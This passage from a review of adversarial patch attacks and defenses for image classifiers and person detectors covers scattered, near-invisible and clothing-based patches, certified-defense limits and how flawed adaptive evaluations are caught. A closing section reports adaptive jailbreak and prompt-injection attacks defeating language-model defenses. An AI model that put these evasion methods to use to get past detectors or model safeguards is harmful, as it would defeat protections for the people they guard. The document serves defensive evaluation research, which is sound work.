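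Wu and colleagues had argued that natural-looking patches are hard to detect because their fine detail, at high frequencies, resembles that of their surroundings. Zheng and colleagues measured the frequencies and found little difference between natural-looking patches and others. They think natural-looking patches are hard to detect because they differ from the patches used to develop the defenses.

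The benchmark compares patches from different attacks using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how similar two sets of images are based on features a neural network extracts. Lower values mean more similar sets. For patches made on DDETR, the distances between the three ordinary attacks ranged from 61 to 97, while the distances from these to the natural-looking patches ranged from 107 to 137.

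The TC-EGA patches on YOLOv2 are an exception that supports their explanation. They don't look natural, but they were at least 142 away from the other ordinary patches, and NAPGuard scored only 47.48 against them, compared with 72.87 against T-SEA. Unfamiliarity seems to matter more than a natural look, although a handful of patches is weak evidence.

In a more direct test, SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard were retrained on the benchmark's patches. NAPGuard's score under DM-NAP rose from 71.37 to 85.71, and the average gain over all three defenses and seven attacks was 15.09 points. For AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, the two attacks left out of training, the average gain was nearly 29 points, so the networks learned more than the particular patches they were trained on. All of these gains are against static patches, and an attacker who knows the retrained network can still search for a patch unlike any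 in the benchmark.

### Certified defenses in the same test

The two certified defenses, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, need limits on the patches to be set in advance, so Zheng and colleagues compared them with the others in a narrower test. It used one, two or three T-SEA patches, though neither certified defense has a result for three. On YOLOv3 with one patch, ObjectSeeker scored 69.16 and DetectorGuard 68.50. Among the empirical defenses, NutNet scored 87.42, NAPGuard 87.37 and LGS 78.37. With two patches, the certified defenses lost less than half a point, while these three empirical ones lost between 2 and 4 points.

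The benchmark paper concludes that PAD and NutNet outperform the certified defenses, which is true of AP under a static attack. But it doesn't report the lower bound that a certified defense guarantees. That bound would be the fair score to compare with NutNet's result under an adaptive attack.

### Printed patches

For the physical test, Zheng and colleagues printed 30 patches and took 540 frames with a phone at three distances, five light levels and many angles. The attack weakened with distance, and AP rose from 60 to 85 at the farthest distance. Defenses did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of head-on to the patch, and better in bright light.

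LGS and NAPGuard removed the printed patch in the examples shown. PAD, nearly the best defense in the digital static test, fell behind many others because it often mistook people for patches and masked them.

They conclude that defenses that work digitally generally work on printed patches too. But when they describe how they chose the 30 patches, they don't mention optimizing them against a defense, so the patches were almost certainly static. The test doesn't show whether an attacker could print a patch that also evades LGS or NAPGuard.

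## Patches that pass defenses they were not optimized against

Most defenses assume that a patch is compact, that it looks out of place, that it covers only a small part of a person, or that it appears in scenes like the ones in the defender's tests. A patch that breaks the defense's assumption may get through even if the attacker optimized it only against the unprotected model. Randomness and blocked gradients made DIFFender and PAD hard to attack directly, but they don't help against such a patch because the attacker doesn't need a gradient through the defense. In this section, a white-box attacker knows the model but not the defense.

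### A patch that one mask cannot hide

PatchCleanser, a certified defense for image classifiers, assumes that a single square mask can hide the whole patch. By default it uses 36 mask positions and works in two rounds:

1. Classify 36 copies of the image, each with the mask in a different position. If all the labels agree, output that label.
2. Otherwise, add a second mask to each copy, again in every position, and look for a copy whose label never changes.

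If the patch fits behind one of the masks, the masked copy of the image that hides the patch keeps the right label wherever the second mask goes, as long as the model can recognize the object with two parts covered. A copy that gets the wrong label because the patch is visible changes label once the second mask covers the patch. To certify an image, the defender checks that the model gives the right label under every pair of masks, which takes 630 classifications.

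*DorPatch* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that splits the patch into pieces of at least 7 by 7 pixels and spreads them across the image. Spreading alone isn't enough, because hiding a few pieces can disable the rest. The attack therefore covers random parts of the image during the optimization. If $x_p$ is the patched image and $O_1,\dots,O_N$ are random occlusions, the main part of the loss is

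$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L_{\text{adv}}\big(f(O_i(x_p))\big)$$

with $N=128$. Attackers average over a randomized defense in the same way. Other terms in the loss limit the number of pieces, spread them evenly and favor smooth or edge-like changes in busy areas, where people are less likely to notice them.

PatchCleanser checks whether predictions agree across masks, so the attacker needs the same wrong label under every mask. The attack first optimizes for any wrong label, then picks the one that occurs most often under the masks and targets it from then on.

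The table gives accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the model labels correctly without a patch. PatchCleanser's mask covers 12% of the image. "Certified wrong" is the share of images for which PatchCleanser certifies a wrong label. LaVAN makes one compact patch, while RP2, an older attack, uses several separate stickers.

| Attack | Patch area | No defense | PatchCleanser | Certified wrong |
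|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaVAN | 3% | 6.2% | 86.3% | 0.0% |
| RP2 | 3% | 0.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| DorPatch | 3% | 4.4% | 11.2% | 38.1% |
| LaVAN | 12% | 0.0% | 81.6% | 0.0% |
| RP2 | 12% | 0.0% | 22.2% | 0.8% |
| DorPatch | 12% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 75.8% |

A patch that exceeds the limits of the proof can still fail. With a 3% mask and a 12% LaVAN patch, no mask could cover the whole patch, but accuracy was still 76.2%. The patch also has to work when partly covered. When He and colleagues left out the random occlusions, their 3% patches reduced accuracy only to between 86.7% and 89.8%, and PatchCleanser certified none of the wrong labels.

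Using two masks at once raised PatchCleanser's accuracy under the 3% patch only to about 16%, and it increased the classifications per image in one round from 36 to 630.

A physical test used two printed photographs of street signs, stuck on a wall with the cut-out pieces of the patch pasted on top. The patch covered 12% of each image. In 1,000 frames filmed from 0.4 and 0.7 meters away, accuracy with PatchCleanser was between 1.4% and 2.4%, depending on the mask size. Under an older attack that makes a single inconspicuous square, accuracy was between 66.4% and 91.4%. The scattered patch took about 30 minutes to prepare, and the square took 5.

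### What the certificate covers

PatchCleanser's proof still holds, but it covers only patches that fit behind one mask, and that assumption fails here. Even the certificates for wrong labels are correct in a narrow sense, because if an image passes the check with every pair of masks, adding another small patch can't change PatchCleanser's answer. But the check doesn't show that the answer was right, because it doesn't rule out a patch already in the image. An operator who reads the certificate as a guarantee of the label would be misled.

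He et al. argue that attacks like theirs can evade every certified defense that assumes a compact patch, because a mask large enough to hide a scattered patch would also hide much of the object. This is plausible, but they tested only one certified defense, PatchCleanser.

The claim that the attacker has no knowledge of the defense needs qualifying. The attacker doesn't need to know the mask size and never runs PatchCleanser during the optimization, but the attack is adaptive in its design. It covers one part of each image copy to fool PatchCleanser and two parts to obtain its certificate, which matches how the defense works.

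The tests by He and colleagues on LGS and Digital Watermarking are closer to a static attack. With 3% patches, accuracy was 35.9% with LGS and 19.6% with Digital Watermarking, compared with more than 98% for both under LaVAN. Without the loss term that favors smooth changes, accuracy with LGS was 75.5%. They added that term mainly to make the patch less noticeable, although they also mention defenses that suppress sharp gradients.

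The protection from adversarial training can also depend on a patch's shape. One CIFAR-10 classifier, trained on attacks confined to an 11 by 11 rectangle (about 12% of the image), fell to 0.9% accuracy under a DorPatch attack with the same total area.

### A patch that is hard to see

Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, introduce the Invisible Adversarial Patch, which keeps the patch in one square but makes it blend into the picture. The attack first looks for a place that strongly influences the classifier and has enough texture to hide changes. It starts from the original pixels there and updates them by

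$$p_{k+1}=p_k-\eta\,\bar g\odot p_k\odot(\sigma+\lambda)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\bar g$ is the gradient averaged over the three color channels, $\sigma$ measures local texture and $\lambda$ is a small constant. Textured areas change more than smooth ones, and the three channels of a pixel change by the same proportion. For example, a pixel with red, green and blue values of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 might become 0.72, 0.36 and 0.18, which is darker but has the same hue. Another term in the loss penalizes changes that people would notice.

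Dutta and Zhang showed 28 people pairs of clean and patched images. They picked out the patched image in 4.2% of the pairs made with IAP and 94.5% of the pairs made with masked PGD, a simpler attack that changed each pixel in the patch by at most 16/255.

To test defenses, they made the patches in advance on an undefended ResNet-50, with "toaster" as the target label. Each patch covered 14% of the image. The table gives the attack success rate after the defense had processed the image. (Jujutsu is a saliency-based defense that repaints the suspected patch.)

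| Defense | LaVAN | Masked PGD | IAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jedi | 50.9% | 68.2% | 78.6% |
| Jujutsu | 0.3% | 95.1% | 99.8% |
| SAC | 3.8% | 11.6% | 100% |
| Digital Watermarking | 54.0% | 79.0% | 89.8% |
| DIFFender | 53.2% | 95.7% | 99.8% |
| DiffPAD | 39.8% | 92.1% | 98.6% |

The result is clearest for SAC, against which IAP always succeeded, while the best of four other attacks succeeded 11.6% of the time. SAC's network had learned to recognize conspicuous patches, so it probably never marked IAP's patches. Against the other five defenses, masked PGD, which simply limits how much each pixel may change, was nearly as effective as IAP, even though 94.5% of the study's answers correctly identified its patches.

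DiffPAD ignores images with a low restoration error, so a faint patch may never trigger it. Dutta and Zhang don't report those errors, but the 98.6% attack success rate is what we would expect if the patch didn't trigger DiffPAD. DIFFender's random draws didn't help against the patch either.

IAP also succeeded less often with smaller patches. On an undefended Swin classifier, its success rate fell from 99.4% with a patch covering 14% of the image to 72.2% with one covering 2%.

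The main limitation is that an invisible patch requires control over the image file. An attacker with that control could often make faint changes to the whole picture instead. Dutta and Zhang reply that important systems, such as face recognition, often process images digitally. For their physical test, they started from a picture of a sticker instead of the original pixels, so the printed patches weren't designed to be invisible. The printed patches fooled undefended classifiers 70% of the time across five photographs of each of five objects.

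### Small pedestrians in large images

A defense may also fail because the scene is unfamiliar. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents P3A, an attack for driving footage. The attacker has only one substitute object detector and the low-resolution INRIA photographs. The attack pads half of the training images to imitate footage in which pedestrians look small, and it does not use the defenses when optimizing the patch.

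They score attacks differently from most papers. AP can fall even if the detector still finds part of the pedestrian, since a box around only the upper body may not overlap the true box enough to count. A car would probably still brake in that case. Their practical attack success rate (PASR) therefore treats a person as missed only if no predicted box touches them at all. An image counts as a success if at least one person is missed, even if the detector finds everyone else.

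The table shows PASR before and after PAD removed suspected patches. For NAPGuard, it shows the AP for detecting the patch itself, where a higher AP is better for the defender.

| Images | PASR without PAD | PASR with PAD | NAPGuard's AP for patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA | 23.25% | 18.02% | 99.46 |
| KITTI | 38.37% | 50.68% | 58.15 |
| bdd100k | 60.04% | 57.32% | 50.91 |
| nuImages | 54.44% | 48.05% | 42.92 |
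| A2D2 | 43.12% | 48.40% | 49.73 |

NAPGuard finds nearly every patch on INRIA, but its AP falls by about half on the four driving datasets, where it often misses the patch or draws too small a box around it. It was trained on photographs like those in INRIA, so the drop is unsurprising. But Cao and colleagues don't report how many pedestrians stay hidden from the detector after NAPGuard masks what it finds.

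They conclude that PAD also works well on INRIA and fails on driving scenes, but their numbers support this less clearly. PAD lowers PASR by 5.2 points on INRIA and by 6.4 on nuImages. It raises PASR on KITTI and A2D2, perhaps because it masks the wrong areas, such as buildings behind pedestrians. Without PASR figures for PAD on unpatched images, it's hard to separate the effect of missed patches from damage PAD itself causes. They attribute both defenses' good INRIA results to training on that dataset, but PAD doesn't train on patches at all.

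### One set of clothes against nine defenses

Clothes give the attacker a much larger area than a patch held in front of the chest. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) first tested how patch size affects Feature Norm Clipping (FNC), which limits unusually strong features inside the detector. When they made the patch 1.5 times as wide, FNC gave no significant protection against patches optimized to beat it. FNC still kept AP above 60 against enlarged patches made for the undefended detector, so enlarging a patch without optimizing it against FNC was not enough to defeat the defense.

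They then optimized a pattern for a shirt and trousers on a 3D model of a person, shifting the pattern slightly at each step to allow for different body shapes. Two people wore the printed clothes and turned in a circle in front of a camera. An attack succeeded if the object detector, Faster R-CNN, made no person detection that had both at least 0.5 confidence and enough overlap with the true box.

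One set of clothes was optimized against only the undefended detector. The "combined" set was optimized at once against that detector, the detector with FNC, and an adversarially trained detector. Among the defenses that first appear here, IDBD detects high entropy and sharp gradients, APE detects unusual internal features, and UDF adds a trained frame to the image. The table gives attack success rates.

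| Defense | Clothes for the undefended detector | Combined clothes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| SAC | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| NAPGuard | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| FNC (targeted by the combined set) | 95.31% | 98.44% |
| APE | 92.19% | 94.53% |
| Jedi | 78.91% | 87.50% |
| UDF | 72.66% | 81.25% |
| LGS | 28.12% | 82.81% |
| IDBD | 25.00% | 69.53% |
| Adversarial training (targeted by the combined set) | 5.47% | 64.84% |

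The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 96.06% against the undefended detector, while the results give 96.09%. The abstract also reports success above 64.84% against all nine defenses, but 64.84% is the exact rate for the adversarially trained detector. The optimization included that detector and FNC, so only seven of the nine defenses were left out of it. The lowest success rate among those seven was 69.53%, against IDBD.

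The detector's results were exactly the same with SAC or NAPGuard as with no defense, both on these clothes and on two other sets. Apparently neither defense detected the clothes as a patch, or at least neither changed the outcome.

In the first column, ordinary static clothes beat six of the nine defenses but had little success against LGS, IDBD and adversarial training. Another set of clothes, optimized only against the adversarially trained detector, succeeded against LGS 78.91% of the time, so an attacker can get past one defense by optimizing against a different one. Zhang and colleagues don't explain why this happened, but an adversarially trained detector may react less to fine noise, which would push the attacker toward coarser patterns that LGS doesn't remove.

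The adversarially trained detector was the most robust to clothes that were not optimized against it, even though its training used only faint changes to whole images, not patches. It doesn't depend on finding a patch, so a larger or unusual patch can't evade it in the same way. It lost much of this advantage once the attacker included it in the optimization.

### From simulation to the street

*REAP* (2022), a benchmark from David Wagner's research group, gives reason for caution about such high success rates. It places patches on more than 14,000 traffic signs in real street photographs and adjusts each patch to the sign's angle, position and lighting. Its experiments suggest that patch attacks are less of a threat than researchers had believed, and that success in simpler simulations doesn't predict how well an attack works in practice.

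The clothes show a similar mismatch between simulated and physical results. In simulation, LGS looked useless against the clothes made for the undefended detector, with an AP of only 0.87. When people wore the printed clothes, the attack succeeded 28.12% of the time. FNC showed the opposite pattern. It had the highest simulated AP after adversarial training, 7.59, but the printed clothes defeated it 95.31% of the time. The two scores measure different things, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a change in ranking. Zhang and colleagues found that Jedi also did better in simulation than in the physical test, which they attribute to unrealistic rendering.

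*REAP* doesn't refute the physical results, because it is still a digital test and its road-sign patches are much smaller than a shirt and trousers. The attack using both garments succeeded more than 80% of the time from the front against every defense tested. It did worst from the side, where the camera sees less of the pattern. The printed patches in Zheng and colleagues' 540-frame test also weakened with distance. A defense may therefore get credit for stopping patches that printing and distance had already weakened.

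Cao and colleagues filmed a person wearing a printed A4 patch from a car moving at about 7 km/h, with no defense running. P3A hid the person continuously for up to 2.3 seconds, compared with 0.4 seconds or less for three earlier attacks. The car started 20 meters away and covered only about 4.5 meters in 2.3 seconds, so the detector must have detected the person at least occasionally before the final approach. A real driving system might have braked by then.

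### How much a real attacker needs to know

IAP beat six defenses without using information about any of them, and the combined clothes beat seven. These results weaken a common objection to adaptive tests, that a real attacker won't know which defense is running. The attacker needs only a general idea of what defenders look for, which anyone can learn from published papers.

Keeping the model secret seems to protect more than keeping the defense secret. He et al. made DorPatch patches on one network and tried them on another, where only 45.3% still worked. They suggest that hiding the model is the best protection available, though an attacker can partly get around it. P3A patches made on YOLOv2 had an average PASR between 31% and 56% on seven other detectors, compared with 17% to 23% for random noise. Dutta and Zhang's query-based version of IAP made five classifiers mislabel images 89%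 to 97% of the time, using at most 12,000 queries per image. None of these models had a defense, so the figures don't show how an attacker would do without access to either the model or the defense.

The attacks also differ in how much control over the scene they require. IAP's invisible version needs access to the image file, which someone standing in front of a security camera doesn't have. DorPatch needs time alone with the object and careful placement of many pieces. The clothes need only a printer, a tailor and someone willing to wear them, so they are probably the most realistic of these threats to a person detector.

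## What reviews of failed evaluations found

LGS and Digital Watermarking are two of many defenses that looked strong until someone attacked them properly. Outside the patch setting, researchers have re-tested batches of such defenses and worked out why the original tests missed their weaknesses. Almost all of this work uses attacks that make a faint change to a whole image, so the success rates don't apply to patches, but most of the advice about testing does. In this section, a white-box attacker knows both the model and the defense.

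### Three reviews

Carlini and Wagner re-tested ten adversarial-image detectors from seven papers. They considered an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, one who knows its design but not its weights, and one who knows everything. Six of the ten did much worse than their designers believed even against the unaware attacker, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. One detector, a small network that takes the classifier's internal features as input, had caught 99% of images from simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and flagged 28% of clean images.

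"Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected," by Carlini and Wagner, tested ten detectors. Against an attacker who knew exactly how the detector worked, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Carlini and colleagues later wrote that the paper had included an attacker unaware of the detector only to show how weak some detectors were, and they asked people not to cite it in support of tests that use such an attacker.

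One detector worked only because MNIST digits have a black border. It checked images along directions in which ordinary images hardly vary, and adversarial digits stood out there because the attacks had left faint gray in the border. The difference vanished on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border. NAPGuard's results in driving scenes suggest that patch detectors can also depend on their test data.

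The detector that switched off random neurons was the hardest to beat. On CIFAR-10, beating it took changes about five times as large, though still invisible to people. Carlini and Wagner called randomization the most promising direction for research. Within a year, Wagner, Carlini and Athalye had reduced several defenses to 0% accuracy, including two that relied on random choices.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reviews nine uncertified defenses from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, whose designers claimed they could withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the paper's attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. The other two used adversarial training, and the attacks could not lower their accuracy below the reported figures. The stronger of the two kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its designers had already run every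 check for gradient masking that the paper recommends.

By 2020 most new defenses came with an adaptive test. Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them, using only known techniques. They write that almost all of the thirteen papers included adaptive attacks, although their summaries describe three with no explicit adaptive analysis. The designers of twelve defenses confirmed the results. Tramèr and colleagues chose each defense to illustrate a different idea, so the thirteen aren't a random sample, but they made the choice before they knew which defenses would fail.

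Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all three reviews and most of the other work in this section, so the evidence is less independent than the number of papers suggests. The designers' confirmations add some independent support, as do the patch re-tests by two separate groups, Chiang and colleagues and Scheurer and colleagues.

### How adaptive tests went wrong

Some attacks optimized a loss that didn't match the defense. One defense trains a network to output a vector close to a fixed target for the correct class, then predicts the class whose target is nearest. Attacks using the usual cross-entropy loss worked badly against it. Tramèr and colleagues optimized the distances to the targets directly, which reduced accuracy to below 0.5%.

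Reviews also found losses that would fail even with a perfect optimizer, because the best value of the loss didn't correspond to a successful attack. This can easily happen with patches. Suppose a detector draws three boxes around a person and reports any box with a confidence of at least 0.5. Patch A leaves confidences of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and patch B leaves 0.45 on all three. Only B hides the person, but an attacker who minimizes the average confidence will choose A, because its average is 0.37 and B's is 0.45. An attacker who minimizes the highest confidence will choose B.

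Other attacks left out part of the defense. Mixup Inference blends the input with random other images and averages the predictions. Its designers' adaptive attack averaged several adversarial images made without the blending step. Tramèr and colleagues put the blending inside the optimization and averaged the gradients, which lowered accuracy from 57% to 43.9%. The same adversarially trained model scored 42.5% without Mixup Inference, so the defense added only 1.4 percentage points. The adaptive attack on PAD also left out a component, using no gradient from the segmentation model that finds the patch.

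An attack can also fail because it targets every part of a defense at once. A defense built from generative models combined four loss terms for each class, and its designers attacked all of them together without success. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that only one term had much influence on the class scores. They reduced accuracy to 1% by attacking that term and matching the class scores of ordinary images to get past the detector.

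Some attacks ran for too few steps. The original evaluation of the Ensemble Diversity defense used 10 steps, each a tenth of the largest permitted change, so a pixel could reach the limit only if every step went in the same direction. Accuracy under this attack was 48%. Tripling the step size reduced it to 26%, running 250 steps reduced it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times per image reduced it to 7%. A different attack, which didn't exist when the defense came out, fooled the model on the remaining images.

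Patch attacks need to be able to make even larger changes, because a pixel may have to go from black to white. With steps of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, a 20-step attack can change a pixel by at most 0.2.

### Checks on the attack

Carlini and colleagues turned failed evaluations into a checklist. They included each item because it would have exposed a flaw in a real evaluation. They warn that the items are neither necessary nor sufficient, and that some of the strongest known defenses don't satisfy them all.

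An attacker who can change an input without limit should always succeed. One of the thirteen defenses reportedly kept nearly 40% accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel by 0.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, such an attacker can turn every image into the same flat gray, and a classifier can then be right 40% of the time only if at least 40% of the images share a label. Another defense detected adversarial speech recordings, and its designers' attack sometimes failed even with no limit on the changes. This convinced Tramèr and colleagues that the attack contained an error. After they corrected several details, the attack succeeded every time, with changes only slightly larger than those needed against an undefended system.

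An evaluator who enlarges a patch should continue until it covers the whole image, not just the object, because a classifier may still recognize a ship from the surrounding water.

A detect-and-mask defense makes this check too easy to pass. Once the patch covers the object, the defense masks both, and a plain gray square would do the same damage. The evaluator should therefore compare the optimized patch with gray and random-noise squares at every size. If all three do equal damage, the optimization adds nothing. If a larger optimized patch does less damage than a smaller one, as in PatchZero's video test, the search probably failed to find an effective patch.

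More steps should not weaken an attack, so if one large step does better than many small ones, the longer search is probably stuck. Carlini and colleagues also recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether success still rises. If it does, the attack had not finished and the defense's reported accuracy is too high. Chiang, Chan and Wu's test of smooth patches against LGS stopped before the attack had finished.

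A universal patch complicates this check because extra steps can overfit the patch to its training images, which makes it less effective on new ones. The evaluator should check for progress on the training images and measure the final damage on new ones.

White-box attacks should be at least as strong as transferred ones, since a white-box attacker could always use the transferred input. In one of the ICLR papers, the transferred attack was stronger. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack but only 67% against images made on a different model. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reduced its accuracy to 30% with BPDA, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

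An adaptive patch should do at least as well as a static one on each image. Feng and colleagues' clamping attack did slightly less damage than the static attack against two of their rules. DiffPAD's adaptive evaluation is more doubtful, because the defense withstood its designers' adaptive attack but not Dutta and Zhang's ready-made patches. The two tests used different classifiers and patches, so their results aren't directly comparable, but the discrepancy is a good reason to repeat the adaptive test.

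Gradient attacks should also beat gradient-free attacks, which only query the system. But Carlini and colleagues note that existing gradient-free attacks do badly against randomized models, so the failure of such an attack against a diffusion defense like DIFFender would be weak evidence of robustness.

The reviews also suggest testing a new attack on defenses that others have already broken. LGS can serve as this test for patch attacks, as its high scores in the RLID and DIFFender papers showed.

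### Planting an adversarial input

A more direct check is to give the attack a problem that has a known solution. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, do this separately for each clean image:

1. Make random copies of the image, some with small changes and some with changes at the limit of the threat model.
2. Run the copies through every layer of the defended classifier except the last.
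3. Train a new last layer to give one label to the clean image and the slightly changed copies, and another label to the copies at the limit. Skip the image if the layer can't separate them perfectly.
4. Run the original attack on the result.

If $f^*$ stands for the unchanged layers and $g$ for the new one, the attack faces the classifier

$$h(x)=g(f^*(x))$$

Every copy at the limit is an adversarial input for $h$, so a good attack should find an adversarial input, though not necessarily one of the planted copies. Zimmermann and colleagues require the attack to succeed on at least 95% of images. They also try about as many random guesses as the attack makes queries, because the attack's success is weak evidence of its quality if guessing works nearly as well.

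A defense with a detector needs two versions of the test. In the regular version, the evaluator plants only inputs that the detector doesn't flag. An attack that ignores the detector could still pass this version if the detector rarely flags inputs in the new task. In the inverted version, the evaluator plants inputs that the detector flags, and the attack must find an input that is also flagged.

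Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen defenses, some of which Tramèr and colleagues had also broken. The original attacks on eleven of them failed the test. Nine of the eleven were already known to be weak, and the test led to new attacks on the other two. For one, the original attack found an adversarial input for only 4% of images. Its code had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. With this fixed and the number of steps raised from 20 to 75, the attack got a perfect test score and reduced the real defense's accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less. The other defense included a detector, which the original attack ignored. That attack scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one. A new attack that took the detector into account reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

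The test can also give the wrong result. Two flawed evaluations passed it. In one, the attack was sound, but its users had set it to move away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the true one, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's errors. In the other, the test was too easy because random guesses succeeded more than 75% of the time. Four of the improved attacks failed the test but still broke the real defenses. A low score is therefore a reason to distrust the evaluation, but it doesn't by itself show that the defense is weak.

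All thirteen defenses address faint changes. For patches, the copies could carry random patches in a permitted region. Weak patches would stay close to the original pixels, while strong ones could take any value. If the defense masks patches, the evaluator would have to use patches that the defense misses, because masking would erase the differences between the copies.

An easier option is to deliberately weaken a defense and check whether the attack exploits the weakness. Carlini and colleagues also recommend this as a test of new attacks. For example, an evaluator could retrain a patch detector to ignore patches that are mostly green, after confirming that such patches can fool the unprotected model. If the attack doesn't then produce mostly green patches, it isn't optimizing effectively against the detector, and its failure against the original detector is weak evidence that the defense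 is robust.

### Defenses for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same pattern in twelve defenses for language models. These defenses try to stop jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce forbidden content, and prompt injections, in which text from a third party hijacks the model. Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. One defense that let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks let through 96% of the adaptive ones. Gradients work poorly on text, so most of the attacks used reinforcement learning or an evolutionary search. More than 500 people also competed to break the defenses. On a subset of the tests, the evolutionary search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the people collectively succeeded in all of them.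 By contrast, Nasr and colleagues say that simple algorithms do far better than any human at image attacks.

### Objections to adaptive tests

A standard test is desirable because adaptive tests take a lot of work, every team does them differently, and no number of failed attacks proves a defense robust. The most popular standard test for faint changes is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks.

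Standard attacks catch many weak defenses. Zimmermann and colleagues describe one defense that kept 32.32% accuracy under its designers' attack but only 0.71% under one of AutoAttack's components. However, AutoAttack had been run on four of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues studied, and it only partly succeeded against two that they broke completely. It also can't be applied directly to defenses that reject suspicious inputs.

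Tramèr and colleagues note that for any fixed attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it. For instance, a defense that recognized only the 94 patches in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark would score very well on that benchmark but stop no other patches. Standard tests are useful for comparing defenses and catching obvious failures, but they can't replace an attack designed for the particular defense.

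The reviews only partly address the computing power and time that adaptive attacks require. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argue that a defense isn't more robust because breaking it takes ten seconds instead of one, and Nasr and colleagues make a similar argument about attacks that take a day on a GPU cluster. This is a good reply to defenders who count slow attacks as protection, but a small research team may still lack the computers or time to run such attacks.

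Sharing code would help more. The reviewers spent five times as long rebuilding the nine ICLR defenses as attacking them. Carlini and Wagner could not get code for seven of the ten detectors they tested. Patch researchers have the same problem. Zheng and colleagues had to rebuild parts of DIFFender before they could test it.

The reviewers agree that attacks can't prove robustness, and Carlini and colleagues prefer a proof wherever one is feasible. Zimmermann and colleagues think a serious flaw in an evaluation should be treated like an error in a mathematical proof, which is reason enough to reject the proof without showing that the theorem is false. A peer reviewer could then reject a patch defense's robustness claim because the adaptive attack ignored the patch detector, without spending weeks building a better attack.
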